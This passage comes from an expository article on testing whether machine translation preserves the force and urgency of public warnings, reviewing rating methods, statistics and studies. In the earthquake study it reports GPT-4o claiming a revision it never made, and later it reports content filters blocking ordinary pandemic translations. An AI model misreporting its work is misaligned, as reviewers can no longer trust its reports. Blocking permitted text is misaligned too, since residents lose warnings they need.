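How far a translation may shift the force of a message depends on the direction of the shift. Weakening the order to boil water could make someone ill, while making it slightly sterner would probably just annoy people. For the forecast, extra certainty is the more dangerous change. Whoever wrote the alert has to set these limits, because a translator can't work them out from the English. That is easy enough for a template the utility uses for years, but much harder for a message drafted during a flood.

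Without a profile, raters have to work out the intended force themselves. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of language models in Indian languages, one native speaker per language scored translations from 1 to 5 for keeping the speaker's intent, including implied meaning, tone, cultural nuance and illocutionary force. A translation that lost a cultural allusion and one that weakened an order could both get a 3. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) has raters infer what the author wanted to achieve and score the translation out of 7, with the top mark for one that "perfectly captures and enhances" the source's functions. Enhancement may suit a novel, but it could easily turn "we recommend the vaccine" into an order.

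A profile also gives reviewers an easier question to answer. When two reviewers checked the same Arabic translations for Magdy and colleagues, the passages they marked as errors mostly overlapped (an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1), but they agreed much less about the type of error (0.48). With a profile, they would only have to decide whether the sentence still orders the reader to boil the water.

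### Rating the original and the translation separately

The most direct test uses two groups of native speakers. English speakers rate how strongly each sentence of the original tells them to act, from 1 (a passing suggestion) to 5 (an order). Speakers of the other language rate the translation on the same scale without seeing the English, because someone who has just read "Boil all tap water" may read an order into a translation that a resident would take as a suggestion. The test should include advice and plain information as well as orders, so that raters use the whole scale.

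Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, used a similar design for urgency. They wrote 100 short disaster scenarios with the help of ChatGPT and translated them with a small version of NLLB. Two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi then sorted the scenarios into six categories from not urgent to critical. Each person read half of the scenarios in English and half in their own language, and the two speakers of a language had opposite halves. This way, nobody rated the same scenario twice, and every scenario had one rating in each of the four languages.

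They report that people's ratings were broadly consistent across languages. But each scenario had only one Greek rating, so a difference of one category could come from the translation or from the rater. Four people rated each scenario in English, and the spread among their ratings can help separate the two because it indicates how much ratings vary without translation. The raters were also graduate students in the United States who worked in English, and the scenarios mostly described emergencies. A reader can tell that a gas leak is urgent even if the translator has softened "must" to "should", so this design tests urgency better than it tests the strength of an order.

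Adding raters to a test would help, but adding sentences may help more. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), five native speakers in each of 15 languages scored translated marketing emails from 0 to 3, including for faithfulness to the original's style. They also rated individual idioms, puns, holiday references and cultural concepts, giving 13,125 ratings in all. A mixed model, a statistical method that allows for some raters being stricter and some phrases being harder, showed that the phrases varied much more (a standard deviation of 1.76 on the model's scale) than the raters did (0.70). If public alerts are similar, an agency with a budget for 500 ratings should have five people rate 100 sentences rather than 50 people rate ten.

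### Pairs that differ only in force

A tester can write two English sentences that differ only in force and run both through the translation system. Native speakers of the target language see the two translations in random order and pick the firmer one, or say that they are equally firm. The score is the share of pairs in which they pick the translation of the firmer English sentence.

| Stronger | Weaker | A possible failure |
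|---|---|---|
| You must boil the water. | You should boil the water. | both become Spanish *Debería hervir el agua* |
| We expect the water to be safe by Thursday. | We hope the water will be safe by Thursday. | both become Spanish *Esperamos que…* |
| You must not drink the water. | You do not have to drink the water. | both become German *Sie müssen das Wasser nicht trinken* |

When two messages that differ in force get identical translations, software can detect the failure without readers. The test should also contain pairs with equal force, such as "Boil all tap water" and "You must boil all tap water". Readers who consistently call one of these firmer may be reacting to a keyword or to sentence length.

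Each reader in this test compares two sentences in one language, so people in different countries don't need to use a scale in the same way. However, a system that always turns "must" into "should" and "should" into "could" would pass on nearly every pair, even though it had weakened every message.

### Asking readers what they would do

A tester can describe a situation and ask readers what they would do. For the boil-water notice, the tester could ask, "It is Wednesday evening and you are making up a bottle for a baby. What water do you use?" and "It is Friday morning and you have heard nothing more from the utility. What water do you drink?" Readers should do worse on the Wednesday question if their translation calls boiling "a good idea", and worse on the Friday question if it promises safe water by Thursday. Open questions are better than yes-or-no ones because a question like "Would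 you boil the water first?" gives away the answer.

The fairest comparison is to take readers of one language and randomly give half of them the machine translation and the other half a translation that a specialist prepared from the profile. If 90% of the specialist's readers and 80% of the machine's readers would boil the water, the tester needs about 200 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

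People don't always do what they say they would. Some of the Tampa Bay residents who understood hurricane warnings stayed at home because of transport or cost. Such obstacles should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between versions is still useful even if the percentages are too high.

### The style-alignment measure

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, proposed a way to compare the style of many texts before and after translation. A scoring model gives the original a number from 0 to 1 for, say, politeness. Another model, trained on text in the target language, scores the translation. The style alignment, A, is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

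A = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score of an original text, yᵢ is the score of its translation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

The researchers trained 14 scoring models, one for each combination of style and language, on texts that native speakers had rated. They then had six systems translate texts from each language into the others.

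| Style | Texts | Languages | Training + test texts | A, GPT-4 | A, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | messages between Wikipedia editors | English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese | 18,238 + 2,280 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Intimacy | social media posts | English, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French, Chinese | 9,491 + 2,370 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Formality | Yahoo Answers posts | English, French, Italian, Portuguese | 6,392 + 1,598 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

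Averaged over all three styles, Gemma-7B scored 0.37, NLLB 0.45, Llama 3.2 0.48, GPT-4 0.49, GPT-3.5 0.51 and Google Translate 0.58. These systems are too old for the ranking to be much use now, but the measure works for any system. Scores also varied with the target language. Google Translate scored 0.66 for politeness from English into Spanish and 0.45 from English into Japanese.

Even a perfect translation would probably score well below 1, because the scoring models make mistakes. Their typical error for politeness was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large given that the scores of text by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese had standard deviations of only 0.20 to 0.23. So Google Translate's score of 0.58 doesn't mean it lost 42% of the style.

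Havaldar and colleagues also asked 18 bilingual people to compare pairs of GPT-4 translations. In each pair, one translation came from a method that raised alignment from 0.60 to 0.70 for politeness and from 0.64 to 0.75 for formality. The raters preferred that method 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality. This supports the measure only modestly, because the raters agreed little with one another. The average correlation between two raters' choices was 0.17 for politeness and 0.25 for formality, according to the appendix of *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*.

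The style alignment measure picks up something that the usual scores miss. COMETKiwi and GEMBA, a method in which a GPT model rates translations, correlated with each other at 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the system, but their correlations with style alignment ranged from −0.55 to 0.24.

The study examined politeness, intimacy and formality, which are matters of register and tone, in chats and forum posts. It therefore provides no direct evidence about force in public warnings. An agency could adapt the method by replacing politeness scores with ratings of how strongly each message tells readers to act.

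### Mean shift and equivalence

The style-alignment measure does not detect a uniform loss of strength, which matters a great deal for warnings. If English speakers rate three messages 5, 4 and 3 for strength and Spanish speakers rate the translations 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is 1, although every message has become a point weaker.

| What happened | Original | Translation | Correlation | Mean shift |
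|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message weakened | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong and weak messages both moved towards the middle | 5, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two messages swapped places | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 5, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the paper by Havaldar and colleagues, an exact match in style gives an alignment of 1, but so do the inexact matches in the top two rows of the table. A caption in the paper describes 1 as an exact match, which is therefore incomplete.

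The mean shift is the average rating of the translations minus the average rating of the originals. It shows the weakening in the top row, but it is zero in the row below, where an order lost a point and a suggestion gained one. This pattern is realistic, since Havaldar and colleagues found that translations drifted towards neutral politeness, with standard deviations of 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13 in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, well below those of native text. They didn't report a mean shift. An agency should calculate the mean shift separately for orders, advice and forecasts, and list the messages that changed most.

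A small mean shift, or none at all, could be due to chance. The usual significance test checks whether the data rule out a shift of zero. If they don't, the translation may be fine, or the test may have been too small to detect a problem. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out any shift large enough to matter. The agency chooses a margin before it sees the results, such as half a point in either direction. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the mean shift and calls the translations equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for translations that are too weak and one for those that are too strong.

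Suppose the ratings of 40 messages fall by 0.2 points on average after translation, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.01, so the translations count as equivalent with a margin of 0.5 but not with a margin of 0.3. With only ten messages and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.66 to 0.26. The usual test would find no significant difference, but the agency couldn't claim equivalence with either margin.

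Setting the margin, which corresponds to the allowed deviation in the profile, is a judgement about safety. One way to set it is to ask native speakers to rate the force of "You must boil the water" and "You should boil the water". If the ratings are 1.5 points apart, a margin of 1.5 would let the translator turn every order into advice, so the margin has to be much smaller. It can also be smaller for weakening an order than for strengthening one.

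The same test works for questions about what readers would do, but it takes more people. If the true share of readers who would boil the water is about 90% for both versions, showing that the two shares are within five percentage points takes about 620 readers per version, compared with about 150 for a margin of ten points.

### Does a 4 mean the same in every language?

The mean shift is reliable only if a 4 from an English speaker means the same thing as a 4 from an Arabic speaker. If Arabic speakers avoided the top of the scale, a perfect translation would appear weaker than the original. A correlation is less sensitive to this because a uniform shift in ratings doesn't change it, whether the translator or the raters caused the shift.

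Survey researchers treat this as a question of measurement invariance, which they often test with the following model:

Y = τ + Λη + e

Y is the rating a person gives, η is what the person actually thinks or experienced, and e is random error. Λ is how steeply ratings rise with η, and τ is the average rating when η is zero. To compare correlations between groups, researchers need Λ to be the same in each group. To compare averages, as the mean shift does, they need τ to be the same too.

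Surveys often fail these tests. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, surveyed refugees in Germany about their experiences with health care, 183 in English and 121 in Arabic. The ratings failed at every level, including the most basic. Adjusting for social and demographic differences did not solve the problem.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed anchoring vignettes to adjust ratings in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People rate short descriptions of invented cases on the same scale they use for their own. In a refugee survey, one vignette described a hospital patient with a private room that staff cleaned daily, while another described a patient who shared a ward with 30 people and found insects in the bed. Everyone reads about the same rooms,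 so differences in these ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. King and colleagues propose correcting for these differences by recoding the answers or using a statistical model.

Recoding replaces each answer with its position among the same person's ratings of the vignettes. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses three vignettes, which turn a five-point scale into a seven-point one. An answer below the lowest vignette becomes 1, an answer equal to it becomes 2, an answer between the lowest and the middle one becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for an answer above the highest.

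For a warning, the vignettes could be a neighbour mentioning a water filter, a doctor advising a patient to drink more, and a firefighter ordering someone out of a burning house. Suppose an English speaker rates the strength of these messages 1, 3 and 4 and gives the boil-water notice a 5. A reader of the translation rates the vignettes 1, 2 and 3 and gives the notice a 4. The translation seems one point weaker, but both people rated the notice above the firefighter's order, so both answers are recoded as 7. If the second person had also rated the firefighter's order 4, their answer would be recoded as 6, and the translation would look weaker.

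Some people rate two vignettes the same or put them in the wrong order, which makes recoding less precise. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* explains that the method also assumes people understand the vignettes similarly and apply the scale to them as they do to themselves. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither assumption held between countries.

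Vignettes also take a lot of work. A full set for the seven questions in the refugee survey has 35. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried using pictures to reduce the burden. Pictures would also be useful for testing translations, because written vignettes need translating too, and a vignette about a firmly worded order could lose its force just as the notice did. But it is hard to show the difference between "must" and "should" in a picture.

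A public agency would probably find it more practical to randomly assign readers of one language to either the machine translation or the specialist's. Both groups use the scale in the same way on average, so the agency can compare their ratings without vignettes, though it has to trust the specialist.

### Checking a model judge against people

Few agencies could pay for raters in every language each time their software changes. Using language models as judges is much cheaper, but researchers often use them in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight did not compare the judge with human ratings or other reference answers, and some others did so only for certain languages. One project built a judge for dialogue in five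 languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

An LLM judge that works in English may behave differently in other languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos, for example, found that a small model's urgency labels for the same scenario changed with the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on 25 languages, with up to 20 per task, and measured how well each model's verdicts on the same content agreed across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. It was lower in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor models trained on more multilingual data were reliably more consistent.

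On translation, the kappas for yes-or-no verdicts were only 0.08 to 0.17. These low values overstate the disagreement, because four of the five judges accepted at least 86% of the translations, and kappa tends to be low when most verdicts are the same. Yes-or-no verdicts were generally steadier than grades from 1 to 5, which is a good reason to ask a judge whether a sentence is still an order rather than ask for a grade. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but *When Languages Disagree* (2026) still found kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets. It also points out that a judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong.

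An agency can correct for a judge's mistakes if it knows how often the judge makes them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how. People label a calibration set, which here would be translations that they have marked as keeping or losing the force of the original. The judge labels the same set. Let q₁ be the share of good translations that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. If the judge then passes a share p of a new batch, the estimated share of good translations is

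(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of translations that keep the force of the original and rejects 70% of those that don't. If a system keeps the force of half its messages, the judge will pass 60% of its translations. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. If a system keeps the force of 95% of its messages, the judge will pass only 87% of its translations. Without the correction, the first system would look better than it is and the second would look worse.

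The correction works even if the new batch has a different share of bad translations from the calibration set, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates probably differ between Spanish and Khmer, so each language needs its own calibration set. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with these error rates and a judge that passes 30% of the batch, about 200 labelled items are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. By the same formula, a judge that passes 70% would need roughly 540 per language, or about 16,000 for an agency with 30 languages. Lee and colleagues reduce the number by labelling a small pilot set and then collecting more of whichever kind of example adds most to the uncertainty. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small.

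Real examples of weakened orders may be scarce, so a tester may have to write some, for instance from the sentence pairs. Written examples could be easier to spot than real mistakes, which would make the judge look better than it is. The agency can also look for patterns in the judge's errors. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) presents a statistical model for testing which features of a text are linked to differences between a model's ratings and people's. An agency could use it to check whether its judge marks down "Boil all tap water" for lacking the word "must".

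Calibration improves the estimate for a whole batch of translations but doesn't identify the bad ones. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), a model judge rated how well translations kept the "ums" and false starts of natural speech. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.93 for whole systems, but at only 0.37 to 0.40 for single segments. *PACT* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings and an automatic score for whether translated speech keeps cues such as urgency and emphasis. A utility could reasonably use a calibrated judge to choose between two translation systems, but it would still need someone who reads Vietnamese to approve Wednesday's notice.

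## How well do current models keep the force of a message?

Researchers have tested translation systems for several qualities related to force, such as urgency, emotion and register. Of the two 2026 studies closest to public warnings, one compared how urgent the same crisis message seemed in different languages, and the other checked whether readers could follow translated earthquake instructions. Neither measured whether readers still recognized orders as orders after translation.

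### One gas leak in six languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that people gave crisis scenarios about the same urgency ratings in translation as in English. They then had a language model do the rating: the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows its labels for three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
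|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak; teams must deploy instantly | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Strong winds, minor damage; help requested | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | no valid label |
| Rivers rising; open shelters and arrange transport | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |

These are extreme cases, which the researchers printed because the labels varied so much, and they don't show that translation weakened the messages. The gas-leak translations keep the urgent words, with *tātaḍīne* ("urgently") in Marathi, *wediyawunu* ("immediately") in Amharic and 必须立即 (*bìxū lìjí*, "must immediately") in Chinese. The drop from Critical to Low or Not Urgent therefore probably comes from Llama 3.2, the model that did the labelling. It officially supports only eight languages, which don't include Marathi or Amharic, and it gave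 valid labels to at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages tested. It was unreliable in English too, where it rated winds that might cause minor damage as High.

Some translations lost force, but the labels didn't show it. The English message about rising rivers tells someone to open community shelters and coordinate transport. The Spanish uses *abriendo* and *coordinando* ("opening" and "coordinating"), which turns the order into a description of work already under way, yet the model's label rose from Medium to High. In the wind scenario, the Marathi and Amharic versions stop after the sentence about damage and leave out the request for help. The Chinese version of the gas leak message wrongly uses 大气泄漏 (*dàqì xièlòu*), which means a leak of atmosphere. The translations all came from a small version of NLLB, so a larger model might have avoided these errors.

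The rating scale mixes urgency with force. The instructions gave an example for each category, all about Covid-19. In the Critical example, movement "must cease immediately", in the High one, masks are "mandatory", and the lower ones use "we urge", "we encourage" and "consider". A rater who followed the examples closely would have been judging both the strength of the command and the severity of the situation. The study is therefore more relevant to force than its title suggests, but its ratings can't separate force from urgency.

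The finding that people agreed across languages is based on eight raters. The paper's text and figure also conflict on which set of label changes came from the people and which from the model, so the size of the gap between people and model is uncertain. The individual examples are still good evidence against using a very small model to sort emergency messages in many languages, or to check that a translated alert is urgent enough.

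### Earthquake instructions that readers misunderstood

Ayvazyan and colleagues took 892 words of earthquake advice from the website of the government of Victoria, Australia, and asked GPT-4o to translate it into Chinese and Spanish with no further instructions. They then cut the text to 442 words centred on passages that looked wrong, ambiguous or awkward, so the results overstate how often the model went wrong. The readers were 62 Chinese-speaking students on a master's course in translation in Melbourne and 55 Spanish-speaking undergraduates in Tarragona. They saw only the translation and answered multiple-choice questions as if they had to survive an earthquake.

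| English | GPT-4o's translation | Readers who understood it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway (unless it is strong and close) | Spanish *No uses una puerta*, "Do not use a door" | 44% |
| The same | Chinese 不要使用门口, "Do not use the doorway/entrance" | 66% |
| Hold on | Spanish *sujétate* | 79% |
| Proceed cautiously (after stopping the car) | Spanish *continúa con precaución* | 25% |
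| Cover | Chinese 掩护, often a military term | 94% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | Chinese for a "to-do list" | 46% |

The percentages are approximate. The number of Chinese speakers is 62 in the text but 65 in a table, and the Spanish percentages are based on 47 or 48 answers rather than 55.

The Spanish doorway sentence keeps its full force, since *no uses* is a clear prohibition, but it doesn't make clear what is forbidden. The original warns people not to shelter under a door frame, but 27% of the Spanish readers thought they shouldn't go through a door and 19% thought they shouldn't open one. The error therefore concerns accuracy and actionability. "Proceed cautiously" is closer to a change of force. The English tells drivers that they can move off again once the shaking stops, but 73% of the Spanish readers took the translation as advice to keep being careful. Drivers who made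 that mistake would stay stopped, which the researchers consider a minor risk.

"Drop to the ground" caused more dangerous confusion. GPT-4o translated it into Chinese as 趴下 (*pāxià*, "get down"), which can mean lying face down. About half of the Chinese speakers' answers to this question were wrong, and many treated a dangerous position as safe. The Spanish translation, *agáchate al suelo* ("crouch to the ground"), is odd, but few people made the same mistake with it.

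The researchers then told GPT-4o to list the features of the best warning texts in simplified Chinese or in the Spanish of Spain, and to revise its translation to match them. The revised Chinese put the main points in bold and moved instructions to the start of sentences, as Chinese readers expect. The revised Spanish turned headings such as "If you are indoors" into questions. The revisions improved the style, and some also improved the meaning. For example, *puerta* ("door") became *marco de puerta* ("door frame"), and the "to-do list" became a list of safety steps.

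The Chinese for "drop" didn't change. The new Chinese version of the doorway sentence, 不要站在门口 ("don't stand in the doorway"), is clearer, but could still refer to the building's entrance. GPT-4o also reported replacing *continúa* with *procede* when it hadn't. Ayvazyan and colleagues conclude that the main remaining problems were of meaning, not style. They didn't repeat the multiple-choice test on the revised versions, so the evidence for improvement comes from their own analysis and the students' opinions.

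The students were not reliable reviewers either. When they revised the first translation by hand with the English available, only 13% of the Spanish group changed *puerta*. In the Chinese group, 44% thought the model's revision of the doorway sentence was better than their own, and a quarter called it more idiomatic. The researchers suspect that the revision's fluent wording hid its imprecision. If so, a model that improves the register of a warning without fixing its meaning could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

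GPT-4o made these errors in October 2024. By April 2025, ChatGPT was translating "doorway" as "door frame" without special instructions, but the problem with "drop" remained. Part of the problem is the English slogan "drop, cover and hold on", which doesn't say what to hold or how to get down. The researchers suggest using the slogan once and then telling people to sit or crawl.

### Letters from a pension fund

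Like a public notice, a pension letter is a formal message from an institution to people it doesn't know, and it often asks them to do something by a certain date. Radunovic (2026), in *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, had GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure Translator translate six Dutch excerpts, four from letters and two from web pages, into seven languages. Thirteen native speakers who worked for a Dutch pension organisation scored the translations out of 10 without knowing which system had produced each one.

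GPT-4 scored 7.9 for correctness and Azure 6.0. For register, GPT-4 scored 8.0 and Azure 5.7, the widest gap of the three criteria. The raters' comments explain much of this gap. Azure mixed the familiar *du* with the formal *Sie* in one German letter, mixed *tú* with *usted* in Spanish, and slipped into the familiar *ty* in Polish. GPT-4 made milder mistakes of the same sort, such as switching between two formal ways of addressing a Polish reader. GPT-4's lead for register was 5.8 points in Spanish and zero in English, with only one rater for each of these languages.

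The comparison was not quite even, because GPT-4 received detailed instructions to preserve meaning, register and readability, and Azure doesn't accept such instructions. Google Translate scored higher than GPT-4 on style alignment in the study by Havaldar and colleagues, but that study used chat messages and forum posts, so both results may hold for the kinds of text tested.

Raters gave a single score for register, which covered formality, cultural nuance and whether the translation was as urgent as the original. A letter with the right formality could therefore score well even if it was slightly less urgent. Some of the raters' comments do concern force. Those who rated Azure's Ukrainian translations reported tense errors that affected deadlines and obligations, which is the same kind of error as turning a forecast into a promise.

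Other comments concerned tone. The Dutch letters use *U komt te overlijden*, a softened way of saying that someone dies. GPT-4 translated this as "when you die", but the rater preferred "when you pass away". Arabic and Ukrainian raters also found the model's wording too direct or too grim. Such bluntness is a fault in a pension letter, but an evacuation notice may need it. A system that had learned to soften every mention of death would therefore translate evacuation notices badly.

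### Emotion, jokes and voices

The round-trip tests of small models in *Beyond Semantics* used 7,386 comments from the website Reddit, which people had labelled with 22 emotions such as fear, anger and gratitude. A classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) then guessed the emotions in the original and in the version that had made the round trip. The loss is

loss = F₁(original) − average of F₁(round trip) over five languages

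F₁ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier finds the emotions that are present without reporting ones that aren't. If the score drops after translation, the translation has probably made the emotions less clear.

The three models' average losses were small, between 2.9 and 4.9 points out of 100. In the worst combinations of model, language, instruction and classifier, which mostly involved Polish, fear lost 17.5 points and anger 15.7. In the best set-up, which used the European model EuroLLM, fear lost about 0.2 points on average, but anger still lost nearly 10. Translating through Spanish lost the least, 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.0 for Polish.

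Asking the models to preserve "the emotions, tone, and intensity" barely helped. EuroLLM improved by about a tenth of a point at most, and the other two models, Aya and Gemma, got slightly worse. The instruction still changed the wording of 27% to 71% of the texts, depending on the model and language. In one Polish example, EuroLLM translated a comment as "I'm so nervous!" with the plain instruction and "I am so angry!" when asked to preserve emotion.

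These comments express the writer's own feelings, whereas a weather warning may be meant to frighten residents without expressing fear. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a warning keeps its force in translation. The classifier was also mediocre on the original English, with an average F₁ of 0.56.

Marketing emails put more weight on humour and local references. Van Doren and colleagues compared seven models and found that GPT-5 had the highest average overall rating, 2.10 out of 3, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 1.97. Aya Expanse 8B, a small model, was last with 1.09. On average across the seven models, style scored slightly higher than content (1.90 compared with 1.79), while GPT-5 scored 2.23 on both. Puns (1.45) and idioms (1.65) scored lowest, while references to holidays scored 2.20.

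Warnings contain few puns, but their slogans can be just as hard to translate. "Drop, cover and hold on" works because each word is short and the reader already knows the drill. Literal translation preserves neither advantage. The marketing results are a reason to have someone check every slogan, but they are poor evidence of how well models translate plain orders such as "Boil all tap water".

In speech, the voice can carry urgency that the words don't. *Beyond Semantics* cites 2024 experiments in which Brazier and Rouas gave translation models information from software that recognises emotion in a speaker's voice. Information about arousal, or how agitated the speaker sounded, improved translation quality most clearly. This is evidence that a speaker's voice can help a system choose its words, but it doesn't show that the translated speech sounds as urgent as the original. An agency would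 need listeners to judge that, since the automatic score in *PACT* agreed only moderately with people's ratings.

### Medical instructions

Hospital discharge instructions consist largely of orders and advice. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections and translated into four languages. Other professional translators graded both versions without knowing which was which, and counted an error as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient.

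| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, Azure | The same, professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The study mainly measured accuracy. In one error, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". But an omission can remove an instruction's force along with its content. One set of instructions told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue medicine. The translation said that the patient didn't feel good and left out the medicine, which turned the instruction into a description of a symptom. Graders considered connotation when they scored meaning. Azure's meaning scores were close to the professionals' in Spanish (4.46 and 4.54 out of 5) but far below them in Somali (2.31 and 4.28).

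Professional translators also made serious errors. At least one clinically impactful error appeared in 20 of the 34 sets of Chinese instructions they translated, compared with 30 of the 34 that Azure translated. The hospital chose Azure over a large language model partly because its staff worried that a language model might invent text. Its language staff also preferred Azure's output, but they compared only two sets of instructions per language. The Dutch raters preferred GPT-4 to Azure, so the hospital's results may not apply to language models.

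Some evidence suggests that language models translate well into Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations of 100 instructions accurate. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole. None of these results shows whether the translations kept the force of words like "must".

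### High- and low-resource languages

Spanish has a huge amount of text to train on and Somali has little, so their results in Seattle fit the usual pattern. But Chinese also has a huge amount, and Azure still made clinically impactful errors in half of the sections. Martos and colleagues point out that machines tend to do worse between languages whose grammar differs greatly. The hospital also trained the system on its own translated documents, which improved the Vietnamese but not the Spanish or Chinese. The supplier didn't offer this option for Somali. The trained version also used more complex language, a change of register that an agency writing for the general public might not want.

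The comparison covering the most languages concerns Covid-19. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested seven commercial systems on about 2,100 sentences in 36 languages, translating both from and into English. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the lowest and highest ChrF++ scores among the seven, out of 100.

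| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 72–75 | 74–75 |
| Swahili | 56–62 | 62–68 |
| Nepali | 49–56 | 67–74 |
| Bengali | 44–51 | 66–72 |
| Amharic | 24–36 | 51–61 |

The scores for translation into English can be compared with one another because the output is always English. Comparisons between the two columns are rougher, since a language that puts a lot of grammar into each word gives a translator more ways to miss a match. Even so, the gap between the columns is large for Amharic and almost absent for Spanish.

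Bansal and colleagues call a system usable for a language if it scores at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on ChrF++. Of the languages that the charity Translators without Borders had marked as priorities for the pandemic, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translating from English, while about half had one for translating into English. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the researchers checked them against a small number of human ratings, only for translation into English.

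Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four freely available models on the same collection of Covid-19 texts and also found that translation into English was generally better than translation from it. On their version of BLEU, NLLB averaged 41 into English and 32 from it, and Aya-101 averaged 33 and 22. X-ALMA, another translation model, did better from English, averaging 17 against 10 into English. Their figures for individual languages deserve little weight. NLLB scored 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde but under 6 for Latin American Spanish. Spanish is one of the easiest languages for machines, so the low score looks more like a fault in the set-up than a real weakness.

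Models are trained on far more text in English than in any other language, so they write English better. Public warnings from an English-speaking agency have to be translated in the harder direction, out of English. In a disaster, an agency using such a model would understand messages from residents who speak other languages better than those residents would understand its warnings.

Translation into English isn't always easy, though. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a visit to an emergency call centre in Ohio that lets people text 911 in 55 languages. An Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker who work with immigrants tried the system, and both had trouble. The software was set up for Modern Standard Arabic, but people normally text in dialect. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but the local Nepali speakers almost always text in Latin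 letters.

Newer models may have the same weakness. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a 2025 study by Khullar and colleagues in which models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 did worse at judging the urgency of health messages in six South Asian languages when people had written them in Latin letters. Staff at the Ohio call centre still prefer phone calls to texts, partly because they can hear distress in the caller's voice. A short, misspelled text from a panicked person gives a translation system much less information.

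### Tests of newer models

GPT-5.4 produced the best translations from English for about half of the major international languages that Bansal and colleagues tested. For low-resource languages, dedicated translation systems usually did better, especially Google Translate. When asked for Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini translated into Sorani, a different variety of Kurdish. OpenAI's content filters also blocked some translations of ordinary pandemic text. A blocked warning is worse than a softened one because residents receive nothing.

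The dedicated systems didn't improve steadily. Microsoft's scores for translation from English fell for almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly rose again by 2026. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 58 to 37, then rose to 59. An agency that tested a system once could have been using a much worse version of it two years later without knowing.

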